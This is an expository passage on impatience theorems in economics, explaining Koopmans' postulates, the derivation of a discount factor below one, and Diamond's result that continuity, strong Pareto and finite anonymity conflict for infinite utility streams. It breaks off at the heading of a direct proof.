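# Impatience theorems for preferences over infinite utility streams

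## What does it mean to be patient about an endless stream of rewards?

Impatience theorems are results in economics and decision theory about preferences over an infinite future. A typical one starts from a few individually reasonable conditions on how an agent ranks endless sequences of utility, and proves either that the agent must favour earlier utility over later or that no ranking meets all the conditions. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it will last for ever and cares about every date equally. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, instead started from simple postulates for preferences over an infinite future and showed that they imply impatience for broad classes of programmes.

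A utility stream is an infinite sequence x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) whose entries give the utility of each period, a number for how well things go in it. The one-period utility set Y contains the utility levels possible in a single period. If Y contains only 0 and 1, each period either brings a reward or does not. Many of the theorems take Y to be all the numbers from 0 to 1.

### One agent or many generations

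An infinite stream x₁, x₂, … can represent either the successive rewards of one agent who lives forever or the well-being of successive generations. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, takes each entry to be the average well-being of one generation, assuming a constant population and setting aside inequality within a generation. Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that a perfectly patient agent who likes higher payoffs must meet formally the same requirements as a planner who treats generations equally and welcomes every improvement. Theorems about one therefore apply to the other.

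The reasons for being patient within one life do not carry over so easily to patience across generations. A person who gives up some comfort now for a greater good later receives the benefit, and *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink 2010) describes this compensation as the traditional rationale for equal concern within a life. An early generation that saves for a later one gets nothing back. Ramsey may have felt this difference, since he was more indulgent about discounting in a talk to a private Cambridge society than he later was in print. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk concerned Ramsey's personal discount rate and the 1928 paper a public one.

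### Why adding up stops working

Suppose first that the future has only T periods. The obvious way to be patient is to rank streams by the sum of their rewards, x₁ + x₂ + ... + x_T. This ranking has the properties we want. The agent can compare any two streams, raising any single reward raises the total, and the order of the rewards doesn't matter. Small changes in the rewards also have small effects, since if each reward changes by at most ε, the total changes by at most Tε.

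When the periods go on forever, total utility can grow without bound. The running totals of (1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and those of (2, 2, 2, ...) are 2, 4, 6 and so on. An agent who records both totals as "infinity" has to call the streams equally good, although the second is better in every period. An agent who refuses to compare infinities cannot rank them at all. With negative utilities, the running totals can also fail to converge, as with (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), where they alternate between 1 and 0. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, counts both the missing upper bound and the failure to converge among the standard worries about treating an infinite future impartially. The bound Tε is also lost, because T is no longer finite.

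Ramsey avoided this in his own problem by assuming a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and adding up the amounts by which each moment falls short of it. If Bliss is 2, the stream (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) has a total shortfall of 1 and (0, 1, 2, 2, ...) a shortfall of 3, so the first is better, and every date counts equally. But the method covers only streams that reach Bliss or approach it fast enough. Both (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) fall short by an infinite amount. Koopmans, in his contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, described Ramsey's method as a neutral utility function on an eligible set of paths. That may be enough for choosing the best path, provided that every path outside the set is clearly inferior, but it does not rank all streams.

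The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number β between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of utility once for each period of delay. The agent then computes

x₁ + βx₂ + β²x₃ + ...

and this total is finite whenever the entries stay within fixed bounds. With β = 0.9 the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) is worth 10 and (2, 2, 2, ...) is worth 20. The price is that dates no longer count equally. Ramsey's illustration was a rate at which utility loses half its weight over a hundred years and three quarters over two hundred, which corresponds to a yearly β of about 0.993.

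### The axioms

To find out whether anything other than discounting would work, economists stopped proposing formulas and asked which properties, called axioms, a ranking should have.

Completeness means that the agent can compare every pair of streams, ties allowed. An agent who considers x at least as good as y only when x is at least as high in every period has incomplete preferences, because that agent cannot compare (1, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, ...).

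A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. This rules out preferences that go in a circle. An agent who prefers whichever stream is higher in more periods violates transitivity. Given three streams that begin (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) and continue with zeros, the agent prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Below, "complete ranking" means a ranking with both properties.

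A real-valued representation assigns each stream a real number, so that one stream gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. The discounted sum is an example. Some complete rankings have no such representation. An agent might compare streams the way a dictionary orders words, by the first period, then by the second if the first is a tie, and so on. This ranking compares every pair of streams, but when Y is the whole interval from 0 to 1, no real-valued function represents it. A theorem that rules out real-valued representations may therefore still allow complete rankings.

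Two axioms require a ranking to respond to improvements. Under strong Pareto, the agent prefers one stream to another if it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one, so (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) must rank above (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). Weak Pareto requires this preference only when every period is better, so it ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...) but doesn't constrain the previous pair. The difference between the axioms matters much more over infinitely many periods than over three, because a ranking of infinite streams can satisfy weak Pareto and still ignore what happens in any single period.

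Finite anonymity formalizes equal treatment by requiring the agent to be indifferent between streams that differ only by a reordering of finitely many periods. For example, the agent must be indifferent between (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, ...). Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, worked with the simplest case, in which the first period is swapped with a later one; repeated swaps of this kind produce every finite reordering. Finite anonymity does not require indifference between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because turning one into the other moves infinitely many entries.

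Stationarity requires that adding or removing a common first period not change how an agent ranks two streams. The agent therefore ranks (4, 1, 3, 0, ...) against (4, 2, 1, 0, ...) just as it ranks (1, 3, 0, ...) against (2, 1, 0, ...). Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, value the property because it guarantees time consistency. Ramsey had already seen the problem that arises without it. Suppose that people in 1928 discount the next fifty years at a high rate and everything after that at a low one. They weigh enjoyments in 2000 against enjoyments in 2050 at the low rate, but people alive in 2000 use the high rate for the same comparison and may well overturn the plan. Stationarity does not imply patience, since an agent with a constant β satisfies it however steeply that agent discounts.

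Separability means that the ranking of outcomes in some periods does not depend on the outcomes held fixed in the others. The discounted sum is separable because common terms cancel. The preferences of an agent who dislikes sudden falls are not. If every later period brings 5, this agent may prefer to begin with (1, 3) rather than (3, 1), but if every later period brings 0, the agent may prefer (3, 1) because it falls to 0 in smaller steps. Separability has the weakest claim of all the axioms to be a requirement of rationality, and Lauwers reports that Koopmans defended it only as an aid to investigation.

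Continuity, finally, means that a strict preference survives small enough changes in the streams. The dictionary agent violates it, preferring (1, 1, 0, ...) to (1, 0, 0, ...) but reversing that preference if the first entry of the better stream falls by a millionth. For infinite streams, one must decide what "small" means, since tiny changes in every period can add up without limit. A topology defines this, and Diamond proved results for two topologies.

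### Impatience, and what resembles it

Take two utility levels, a and b, with a better than b. Impatience is a preference for (a, b, rest) over (b, a, rest), where "rest" stands for the same continuation in both streams. The impatient agent wants the better outcome first, everything else being the same. For an agent who discounts, the difference between the two streams is

(a + βb) − (b + βa) = (a − b)(1 − β),

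which is positive for every β below 1. With a = 2, b = 1 and β = 0.9 it comes to 0.1. Only at β = 1 does it vanish, and there the infinite sum breaks down. The factor that makes the total finite is thus the same factor that makes the agent impatient.

Finite anonymity rules out this preference, since (b, a, rest) is a reordering of (a, b, rest) and the agent must be indifferent between them. It also rules out a preference for saving the best for last. Conversely, an agent with transitive preferences who is always indifferent to swapping the rewards of two neighbouring periods satisfies finite anonymity, because a sequence of such swaps can produce any finite reordering.

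Plenty of people want things sooner without being impatient in this sense. Pure time preference means giving later utility less weight only because it is later, and one has to separate it from the other grounds on which people discount. Growth is the main one. In the formula that Greaves sets out, the Ramsey equation, the discount rate on consumption is

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g the growth rate of consumption, and η a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The French Lebègue Report of 2005 set δ at zero, g at 2 per cent a year and η at 2, and so discounted goods at 4 per cent a year with no pure time preference. A utility stream already includes this effect, because its entries are utilities. If a richer generation gets less from an extra loaf, its entry rises by less.

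Uncertainty works similarly. Brink points out that a person is less likely to be alive at a more distant date, so it is sensible to discount a future good by its improbability. Someone who does this still has equal concern for all times, since they would discount an equally unlikely good tomorrow by the same amount. Ramsey named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor that his model neglected. The streams here are certain, so we can't address whether a risk of extinction can serve as a discount factor until we introduce chance.

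Brink discusses a case that the axiom handles less well. Some philosophers hold that a life which goes from bad to good is better than one with the same moments in reverse. Someone who believes this can care equally about every part of life and still care about the order. So on the one-agent reading, finite anonymity is slightly stronger than the absence of pure time preference, because it also assumes that the pattern of a life adds nothing beyond the entries.

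### The case for equal treatment

The classic defence of neutrality comes from the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and it covers both readings of a stream. For a single life, Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He thought of a person's good as a quantity made up of similar parts, and argued that timing alone gives no reason to care more about one part than another, after allowing for differences in certainty and capacity for happiness. For generations, he argued that the date of a person's existence cannot alter the value of that person's happiness, and that utilitarians must care about posterity as much as about their contemporaries, again allowing for uncertainty. Ramsey wrote more bluntly that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the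 imagination".

Support for temporal neutrality within a single life extends well beyond utilitarians. John Rawls, in a passage quoted in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, sided with Sidgwick and called the avoidance of pure time preference a feature of rationality in an individual. Neutrality between generations meets more resistance because it can require very heavy saving. On Ramsey's illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Some economists conclude that the present generation may discount the future. Greaves also records the reply that later utility can be worth just as much as present utility even if nobody has a duty to maximise the total. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since heavy saving is a reason to doubt that morality demands so much but a poor reason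 to think that later utility is worth less.

Finite anonymity is trivial to satisfy on its own. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) gives the example of a function that assigns the same value to every stream. This function is complete, continuous, stationary and neutral, but it is useless because it never ranks an improved stream above the original. On bounded streams, the discounted sum satisfies strong Pareto and every other axiom above except finite anonymity. According to Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, the impossibility results in this literature come mainly from the tension between Pareto and anonymity. Yet over any finite number of periods, the plain sum satisfies both, and is also complete and continuous. The question is therefore which of these axioms conflict when the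 number of periods is infinite.

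## How do Koopmans' postulates lead to a discount factor?

Koopmans started with an agent's ranking of consumption programmes, which are infinite sequences x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) whose entries describe what the agent consumes in each period. He derived the utility of a single period from this ranking. He was following the example of expected utility theory, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived a utility function from conditions on choices between lotteries. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page in the HET Website's guide to the history of economic thought, explains the appeal of this approach. Economists who defended discounting as a mere taste could not say why nearly everyone should share it, and deriving it from simpler conditions would supply a reason.

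Koopmans assumed that some real-valued function V represents the ranking, and imposed five postulates: continuity, sensitivity, no complementarity between periods, stationarity, and the existence of a best and a worst programme.

### What each postulate rules out

Continuity limits how abruptly V can change. Koopmans measured the distance between two programmes by the largest gap in any single period, the sup-norm distance. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state the condition exactly. For every programme x and every tolerance ε > 0, there must be a distance δ > 0 such that, if the agent finds y as good as x, every programme within δ of y has a value within ε of V(x). This excludes the dictionary agent. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, credit Koopmans with first noticing that such a condition can contain an assumption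 about how little the agent cares for the distant future.

Sensitivity requires that some change in first-period consumption, with everything later held fixed, changes V. An agent who looks only at the level that consumption eventually approaches violates it. The postulate is weaker than the ethical reading that HET Website gives it, in which a planner may not disregard the starvation of the first generation just because infinitely many later ones gain. A planner with β = 0.999 satisfies sensitivity but would still take one unit of utility from the first generation to give 0.0011 to every later one, because the discounted gains total 0.0011 × 999, or about 1.1.

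The absence of complementarity means that the agent's ranking of first-period alternatives must not depend on what follows, and the ranking of continuations must not depend on what happens in the first period. Someone who wants fish today if they will eat meat tomorrow, and meat today if they will eat fish tomorrow, violates the first condition. Someone who prefers a quiet future only after an exciting start violates the second.

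Stationarity requires that V(x₁, y) ≥ V(x₁, z) exactly when V(y) ≥ V(z), where y and z are infinite streams that can follow x₁. It rules out an agent who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow but prefers two apples on day 31 to one on day 30.

The last postulate requires one programme that is at least as good as all the others and one that is at least as bad. This rules out consumption that can keep improving without limit. Koopmans seems to have regarded the postulate as dispensable, but it turned out to matter more than he thought.

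### The recursive form

Stationarity already gives V a definite shape. Suppose that two programmes begin with the same x₁ and that their continuations are equally good. Then the whole programmes are equally good as well. So once x₁ is fixed, nothing about the continuation matters except its value, and a better continuation makes a better programme. In symbols,

V(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) = W(x₁, V(x₂, x₃, ...)),

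where W increases with its second argument. Economists call W the aggregator and call a V of this kind recursive utility. The first half of the complementarity postulate adds that the agent ranks first-period alternatives in the same way whatever follows, so a single one-period utility u(x₁) can take the place of x₁ in the formula.

The discounted sum is the special case W = u(x₁) + βV(x₂, x₃, ...), but many other aggregators qualify, including some in which the discount factor varies with consumption. Becker and Boyd give economic reasons for letting it vary. A consumer with a constant β who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit unless the interest rate exactly matches the rate of impatience. And if households have different constant discount factors, the most patient one ends up owning all the capital, while the others spend their wages servicing debt. Recursive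 utility avoids both results because impatience can change as the household grows richer or poorer.

### From recursion to a sum

To obtain the discounted sum, Koopmans needed a stronger separability condition, under which the agent's ranking of what happens in the first two periods does not depend on any later period. Without it, an agent may give up more today for the sake of tomorrow if the times after tomorrow are bad than if they are good. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, call this condition "particularly questionable from an ethical perspective". In the rankings they study, the present generation's well-being counts only if the future is better off. How a planner should trade off the first generation's well-being against the second's then depends on how well later generations live, which the condition rules out.

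For an agent who does satisfy it, Bleichrodt and colleagues start their proof with the pair of periods {1, 2}, which is separable, meaning that its ranking is independent of the other periods. Stationarity allows us to put a common period in front, so {2, 3} is separable too, then {3, 4}, and so on. The whole future from any date onwards is also separable. A theorem that the economist William Gorman published in 1968 then extends separability to other sets of periods. If two overlapping sets are separable, so is the set that remains after removing their overlap. For example, {1, 2} and {2, 3} together yield {1, 3}. Repeating this step covers every set of periods.

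Once every set is separable, and the ranking is continuous, a standard result in the theory of measurement turns it into a sum. Bleichrodt and colleagues apply it to programmes that eventually settle at some constant level c. The value of such a programme is

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + ... + V_T(x_T) + R_T(c),

with a separate function for each of the first T periods and one for the constant remainder. Now stationarity does its work a second time. Delaying everything by one period must leave the ranking unchanged, so the functions V₂, V₃, ... have to represent the same preferences as V₁, V₂, .... Two sums can represent the same preferences only if they differ in their unit and their zero point. Each period's function is therefore the previous one multiplied by a fixed positive number β. Writing u for V₁ gives

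V(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) = u(x₁) + βV(x₂, x₃, ...).

The axioms so far fix a constant exchange rate, β, between neighbouring periods, but they don't require β to be less than 1. It could equal 1, which would weight all periods equally, or exceed 1, which would give later periods more weight.

### Why the factor must be below one

The remaining step takes a few lines. Consider a stream that brings the same outcome a in every period and call its value v(a). Removing the first period leaves the same stream, so

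v(a) = u(a) + βv(a), and hence (1 − β)v(a) = u(a).

If β = 1, the left side is zero. Then u(a) = 0 for every a, no outcome is better than any other in any period, and sensitivity fails.

If β is greater than 1, the equation has the solution v(a) = u(a)/(1 − β), but the denominator is negative, so a better outcome makes a worse constant stream. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe such an agent as preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. For example, let β = 2, u(cake) = 1 and u(bread) = 0. Three days of cake followed by bread forever are worth 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, bread forever is worth 0, and cake forever is worth −1. Ranking cake forever below bread forever violates monotonicity, which requires that a stream with better consumption in every period be better overall.

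Only values between 0 and 1 remain, and an agent who discounts by such a factor is impatient.

This derivation assumes that every constant stream has a finite real value. If an agent can assign a stream infinite value, β = 1 is compatible with u(a) = 1, because ∞ = 1 + ∞. But every constant stream with positive utility then has the same value. A number system with infinitely large numbers of different sizes can distinguish them.

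Koopmans introduced the premise by assuming a real-valued V on all programmes. Bleichrodt and colleagues do not assume V, but they require preferences over eventually constant programmes to be complete and continuous. This requirement excludes an agent who compares running totals without discounting. Such an agent prefers the utility stream (1, 5, 5, 5, ...) to (0, 5, 5, 5, ...) by one unit. But lowering each 5 in the first stream by a millionth reverses the preference, because that stream's running total then falls behind for good after about a million periods. For this agent any permanent loss, however small, outweighs any gain in a single period, and no finite exchange rate can express that. The preference is unusual but not obviously mistaken, and Diamond's theorem shows that continuity and equal treatment conflict even without stationarity.

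### Impatience without a sum

Koopmans' 1960 theorem covers recursive utility in general, so he claimed impatience only for broad classes of programmes. Impatience for one of these classes is simple enough to derive here.

Let a be a better outcome than b. Let P be the value of (a, b, a, b, ...) and Q the value of (b, a, b, a, ...). Then P is greater than Q. For if P were no greater than Q, we would have

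Q = W(b, P) ≤ W(b, Q) < W(a, Q) = P,

which is a contradiction. Now take any continuation whose value lies between Q and P. Suppose also that the far future matters little enough that placing the same pair in front of a continuation, again and again, moves the value ever closer to that of repeating the pair forever. Placing (a, b) in front then moves the value up towards P, and placing (b, a) in front moves it down towards Q. The agent therefore prefers to receive a first.

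Outside that range the argument gives no answer, and impatience can fail. Suppose there are three levels of consumption, b, a and c, from worst to best, with these aggregators for a continuation worth v:

- W(b, v) = v/2
- W(a, v) = v/2 + 0.01 + v²/5
- W(c, v) = v/2 + 1/2

The value of c forever is 1, that of a forever is about 0.02, and that of b forever is 0. The outcome a is better than b whatever follows. But if c forever comes after them, a and then b gives W(a, 0.5) = 0.31, whereas b and then a gives W(b, 0.71) = 0.355, so the agent prefers to have the worse outcome first. This is because replacing b with a adds more value when what follows is better, so the agent prefers a immediately before c forever. One can fill in the consumption levels between these three by interpolation, and the five postulates still hold.

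The same example shows what the stronger separability condition adds. If the continuation is b forever instead, having a first is worth 0.01 and having b first is worth only 0.005, so the agent now prefers to have a first. The agent's ranking of outcomes in the first two periods therefore depends on what happens in later periods, which is impossible if V is additive.

Koopmans had at first conjectured something stronger, which concerns whole blocks of periods. If repeating block a forever is at least as good as repeating block b forever, then a followed by b should be at least as good as b followed by a, whatever comes next. The conjecture is false for recursive utility in general, and the three-level example refutes it with blocks that are only one period long. It does hold when the aggregator has the form

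W(x₁, v) = g(x₁) + d(x₁)v, with d(x₁) between 0 and 1,

so that the discount factor may depend on present consumption but the continuation enters linearly. In that case repeating a forever is worth g(a)/(1 − d(a)), and a line of algebra turns the comparison of two such fractions into the comparison of the two orders. Blocks of any length have the same linear form, so the argument covers them too.

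An agent who satisfies the postulates still cannot be neutral about timing. Neutrality requires indifference between the two orders under every continuation, and the argument with P and Q produces continuations under which the agent must strictly prefer the better outcome first. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans summarised his work as showing that no utility function on all consumption paths is neutral about timing and also satisfies the other postulates. That is a safer statement of the general result than "the postulates imply impatience".

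### Time perspective

Diamond, Koopmans and Williamson (1962) studied a related property of recursive utility, time perspective, in *Stationary Utility and Time Perspective*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1964. If two programmes, one better than the other, are both delayed by a period and the gap is filled with the same consumption in each, time perspective means that the difference in value between them shrinks, much as two distant objects look closer together than two near ones. The discounted sum clearly has this property, because the delay multiplies the difference by β.

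The postulates guarantee that at least one utility scale has this property, but other scales for the same preferences may lack it. Only the order of V's values has meaning in Koopmans' theory, so any rescaling that preserves this order represents the same preferences. Suppose that β = 0.9, that two programmes are worth 2 and 1, and that delaying both by one period adds a common first period worth 5. After the delay they are worth 6.8 and 5.9, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.9. Squaring all the values, which are positive, preserves their order, but the delay now increases the difference from 3 to about 11.4.

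Time perspective implies impatience when V is additive, but not in general. HET Website presents it as central to the case for impatience, comparing the pair (3, 3, 3, ...) and (2, 3, 3, ...) with the same pair delayed by one period. The first pair differs by one unit now and the second by one unit in the next period, so if the later difference in value is smaller, a unit now must be worth more than a unit later. This step requires an additive V, which the page assumes. In the three-level example, every delay shrinks differences in value to at most nine tenths of their former size, yet the agent still prefers to have the worse outcome first when a long run of c follows. This can happen because time perspective concerns only how the value of the continuation fades, while impatience also depends on how the first two outcomes interact with what follows them.

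### Repairing the theorem

Koopmans' additive theorem had a technical flaw that went largely unnoticed for decades. He suggested that the theorem would hold without the postulate that a best and a worst programme exist, so that utility could rise without limit. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the other assumptions still imply that utility is bounded.

Their argument lets consumption be any non-negative amount of money and divides all programmes into those with a finite discounted sum and those with an infinite one. Every programme in the infinite group must rank above every programme in the finite group. The finite group has no best member, since one can always raise first-period consumption a little, and the infinite group has no worst member, since one can always lower some positive entry a little. Koopmans also assumed that the values of V fill an interval, which cannot split into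 a lower part without a highest point and an upper part without a lowest one, so one group must be empty. This must be the infinite group, because constant programmes have finite sums. But if u were unbounded, one could construct a programme with an infinite sum by letting the utility of period t exceed 1/βᵗ⁻¹, so u must be bounded. Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility have the same unintended consequence.

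Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring the agent to rank every programme. They allow any set of programmes that includes all the eventually constant ones, and they require continuity only among programmes that are constant after a given date. Two conditions replace the continuity that Koopmans had imposed on infinite programmes. Constant equivalence requires that the agent find each programme exactly as good as some constant programme. Tail robustness requires that if the agent prefers a programme x to a constant programme c, the agent still prefers x when c replaces everything in it after a sufficiently late date, and likewise if the agent prefers c to x. Together with sensitivity, stationarity and the separability of the first two periods, these conditions hold exactly when the agent maximises a discounted sum with a continuous u. The discount factor is then unique,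 and only the unit and zero point of u are arbitrary.

Tail robustness fails for the agent with β = 2 who likes cake. This agent prefers cake followed by bread to bread forever, however late the switch comes, but does not prefer cake forever to bread forever. The condition also matters in economic applications. If consumption can grow at 2 per cent a year and u is the square root of consumption, utility can grow by about 1 per cent a year. The discounted sum then stays finite on all such programmes only if β is below roughly 0.990.

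For unbounded programmes, tail robustness does to some extent assume the impatience that the theorem should prove, because it limits the influence of the remote future. But Bleichrodt and colleagues also show that monotonicity alone can replace tail robustness if all programmes stay within fixed bounds, or if all of them eventually become constant, so in those cases the theorem doesn't need to assume that the far future matters little. The constant-stream equation also rules out β = 1 before tail robustness is used, so a patient agent's preferences conflict with completeness and continuity.

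### Does rationality require stationarity?

Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical of Koopmans' conditions empirically, and people's choices do violate it. These violations led to models of hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay. Whether the violations are irrational is a separate question. Those who say they are usually argue that an agent who violates stationarity is time-inconsistent and will make plans and then abandon them.

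But stationarity is a property of the agent's ranking at a single date, whereas time consistency requires the agent to still rank the remaining options as before when a later date arrives. The two coincide only if the agent applies the same ranking at every date, counting delays from that date. Dubey and Laguzzi's point that stationarity guarantees consistency relies on this further assumption.

Consider an agent who gives the utility of dates 1, 2, 3 and 4 the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Offered 10 units at date 1 or 20 at date 2, the agent takes the 10, which count for 10 against 5. If the agent also chooses at date 1 between 10 units at date 3 and 20 at date 4, it picks the 20, which count for 1.25 against 1.11. This reversal violates stationarity. If the weights are attached to calendar dates, the agent still uses 1/9 and 1/16 at date 3 and keeps to the plan. If they are attached to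 delays from the present, then once date 3 arrives it has weight 1 and date 4 has weight 1/4, so the agent switches to the 10. An agent of this second kind might pay at date 1 to arrange the later reward and pay again at date 3 to undo the arrangement.

An agent's ranking can also be stationary on each day but change from one day to the next. This happens if the agent discounts with β = 0.9 today and will discount with β = 0.5 tomorrow. Today the agent prefers 12 units the day after tomorrow to 10 units tomorrow, but tomorrow the agent will prefer the 10 units.

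So consistency commits a rational agent to stationarity when combined with the idea that a date has no importance of its own, but not by itself. Most people who reject pure time preference accept that idea, since weights on calendar dates favour some periods over others, just as a discount factor does. Preferences may change with the date for sound reasons, such as a danger that will soon pass, but these reasons concern risk or circumstances. Habits are a harder case, because an exciting first period may change what the agent enjoys afterwards. If the entries of a stream are utilities, though, they already include that change. An agent who does not discount therefore has good reason to keep stationarity when comparing streams that differ in only finitely many periods, although stationarity conflicts with stronger forms of anonymity, which permit infinitely many periods to change places.

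### What Koopmans concluded about ethics

Koopmans did not take his theorem as proof that discounting is right. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) held that the question "should not be settled entirely on a priori grounds". He thought most decision makers would first want to know what a criterion would require of them in given circumstances, and he tried out several.

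In a simple model of saving with a constant population, a lower discount rate leads to more capital and permanently higher consumption, but lower consumption in the near future. With discounting, distant generations don't get that higher level because reaching it would require a large sacrifice now. Koopmans called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Even a zero rate is possible in this model if we follow Ramsey and count shortfalls from Bliss.

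The planner can no longer avoid discounting once population grows and each generation's utility is weighted by its size. If population grows by 3 per cent a year, the discount rate has to be at least 3 per cent for an optimal path to exist. If the planner uses a zero rate and ignores utility after a century, the resulting plan is absurd, because consumption surges towards the end of the century while the capital stock runs down.

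A second model supports the opposite conclusion. People live off a resource that they cannot replace, and they die out when it is gone. Without discounting, everyone who lives receives the same share. Discounting gives larger shares to those who come early and makes the resource run out sooner, so some people who would otherwise have lived are never born. Koopmans said he did not mean this model to be realistic. He used it only to show that one cannot decide fairly how much to discount without knowing what opportunities people at different dates will have.

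Ten years earlier, Koopmans had drawn a broader lesson from the case of a growing population. He suggested in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that the open-ended future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". A discussant in the same volume objected that this moved too quickly from mathematics to preferences. The discussant argued that if time ran infinitely far in both directions, a stationary economy would permit only a zero discount rate, and by Koopmans' reasoning people would then have no choice of time preference.

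The objection has force against the growth models. When no path is optimal, there is a better plan for every feasible one, but the preferences that rank the plans may still be coherent. An agent who wants the largest whole number has the same difficulty. The objection does not apply to the 1960 theorem, which concerns the preferences themselves and shows that no real-valued V can be neutral about timing and satisfy the other postulates. The theorem does not determine which postulate to drop, and Koopmans did not think that economists could settle such questions. He ended his Nobel lecture by saying that an economist may invent criteria and examine their implications, but takes part in the final choice as a citizen too.

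## Can preferences be continuous and still treat every period alike?

Koopmans derived impatience from several postulates together, so it is hard to tell which of them a neutral agent violates. Diamond asked what continuity and sensitivity to improvements imply without stationarity or separability. His 1965 theorem shows that no complete ranking of streams with entries between 0 and 1 satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity in the sup-norm distance. Lauwers reports that Diamond credited the result to Yaari.

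If an agent's preferences are continuous, a strict preference between two streams survives small changes to both, so the strength of the continuity requirement depends on which changes count as small. The sup norm measures the largest gap between streams in any one period. The product topology compares streams in only finitely many periods at a time, and the conflict between continuity in this topology and equal treatment of periods can be proved in a few lines.

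### A reward that keeps receding

Let eₙ be the stream with 1 in period n and 0 everywhere else. By strong Pareto, the agent prefers e₁ to (0, 0, 0, ...). As n grows, eₙ approaches (0, 0, 0, ...) in the product topology, because the value in any given period is 0 once n has passed that period. Continuity therefore requires the agent to prefer e₁ to eₙ for every sufficiently large n. But swapping the first and nth periods turns e₁ into eₙ, so finite anonymity requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

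Pareto enters this proof only once, and a second argument does without it. Suppose that an agent with a complete ranking prefers some stream x to another stream y. Build two new streams from their first N entries:

(x₁, ..., x_N, y₁, ..., y_N, 0, 0, ...) and (y₁, ..., y_N, x₁, ..., x_N, 0, 0, ...).

Suppose an agent strictly prefers stream x to stream y. Form one stream from the first N entries of x followed by the first N entries of y, and another with these two blocks swapped, and give both the same tail. As N grows, the first stream approaches x and the second approaches y in the product topology, so an agent with continuous preferences must prefer the first when N is large. But the two streams are finite reorderings of each other, so an agent who satisfies finite anonymity must be indifferent between them. An agent who meets both conditions therefore has no strict preferences at all.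 Shinotsuka's *Equity, continuity, and myopia* reaches the same conclusion for the Mackey topology, which is finer than the product topology but coarser than the sup-norm topology.

### Small gains that last forever

Neither argument works for the sup norm. The stream eₙ stays at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, ...) however late the reward comes, so continuity does not justify neglecting it. The difficulty here comes from tiny but permanent gains.

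An agent who compares running totals without discounting prefers (0.001, 0.001, 0.001, ...) to (1, 0, 0, ...), because the small gains overtake the single unit after a thousand periods and stay ahead. The same holds for (ε, ε, ε, ...) with any positive ε. As ε shrinks, (ε, ε, ε, ...) approaches (0, 0, 0, ...) in the sup norm, since the gap is ε in each period. But strong Pareto ranks (0, 0, 0, ...) below (1, 0, 0, ...), so the preference reverses at the limit.

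Patient agents who add up utilities differently face the same problem, though showing why takes more work. Suppose an agent compares a stream x with the constant streams (c, c, c, ...) as c rises from 0 to 1. The constant stream is no better than x at c = 0 and no worse at c = 1. Completeness means the agent can compare x with every constant stream in between, and continuity rules out a jump from worse to better, so the agent must be indifferent at some level of c. That level, V(x), is unique because a higher constant stream is always strictly better. If the agent prefers x to y, then V(x) is greater than V(y), so V is a real-valued representation of the agent's preferences. The agent who compares running totals has no such level for (1, 0, 0, ...), because it prefers every positive constant stream to (1, 0, 0, ...) but prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to the constant stream of zeros.

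Diamond gave conditions under which a continuous utility function exists. Completing the proof of his theorem also requires Basu and Mitra's 2003 result that no real-valued function on infinite utility streams satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

It is not obvious why V should be impossible, because streams with finitely many positive entries cause no conflict. Consider an agent who values a stream by the highest discounted sum that rearranging its entries can reach or approach, with β = 0.9. A single reward of 1 is worth 1 whenever it comes, the same as 0.1 in every period. Two such rewards are worth 1.9. If no entry changes by more than ε, the value changes by at most 10ε, so the ranking is continuous in the sup norm. It also satisfies finite anonymity and, among streams with finitely many positive entries, ranks every improvement higher. It can fail to do so only when infinitely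 many entries are positive. For example, (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) are both worth 10, because rearrangement can delay the single bad period arbitrarily long.

### A direct proof

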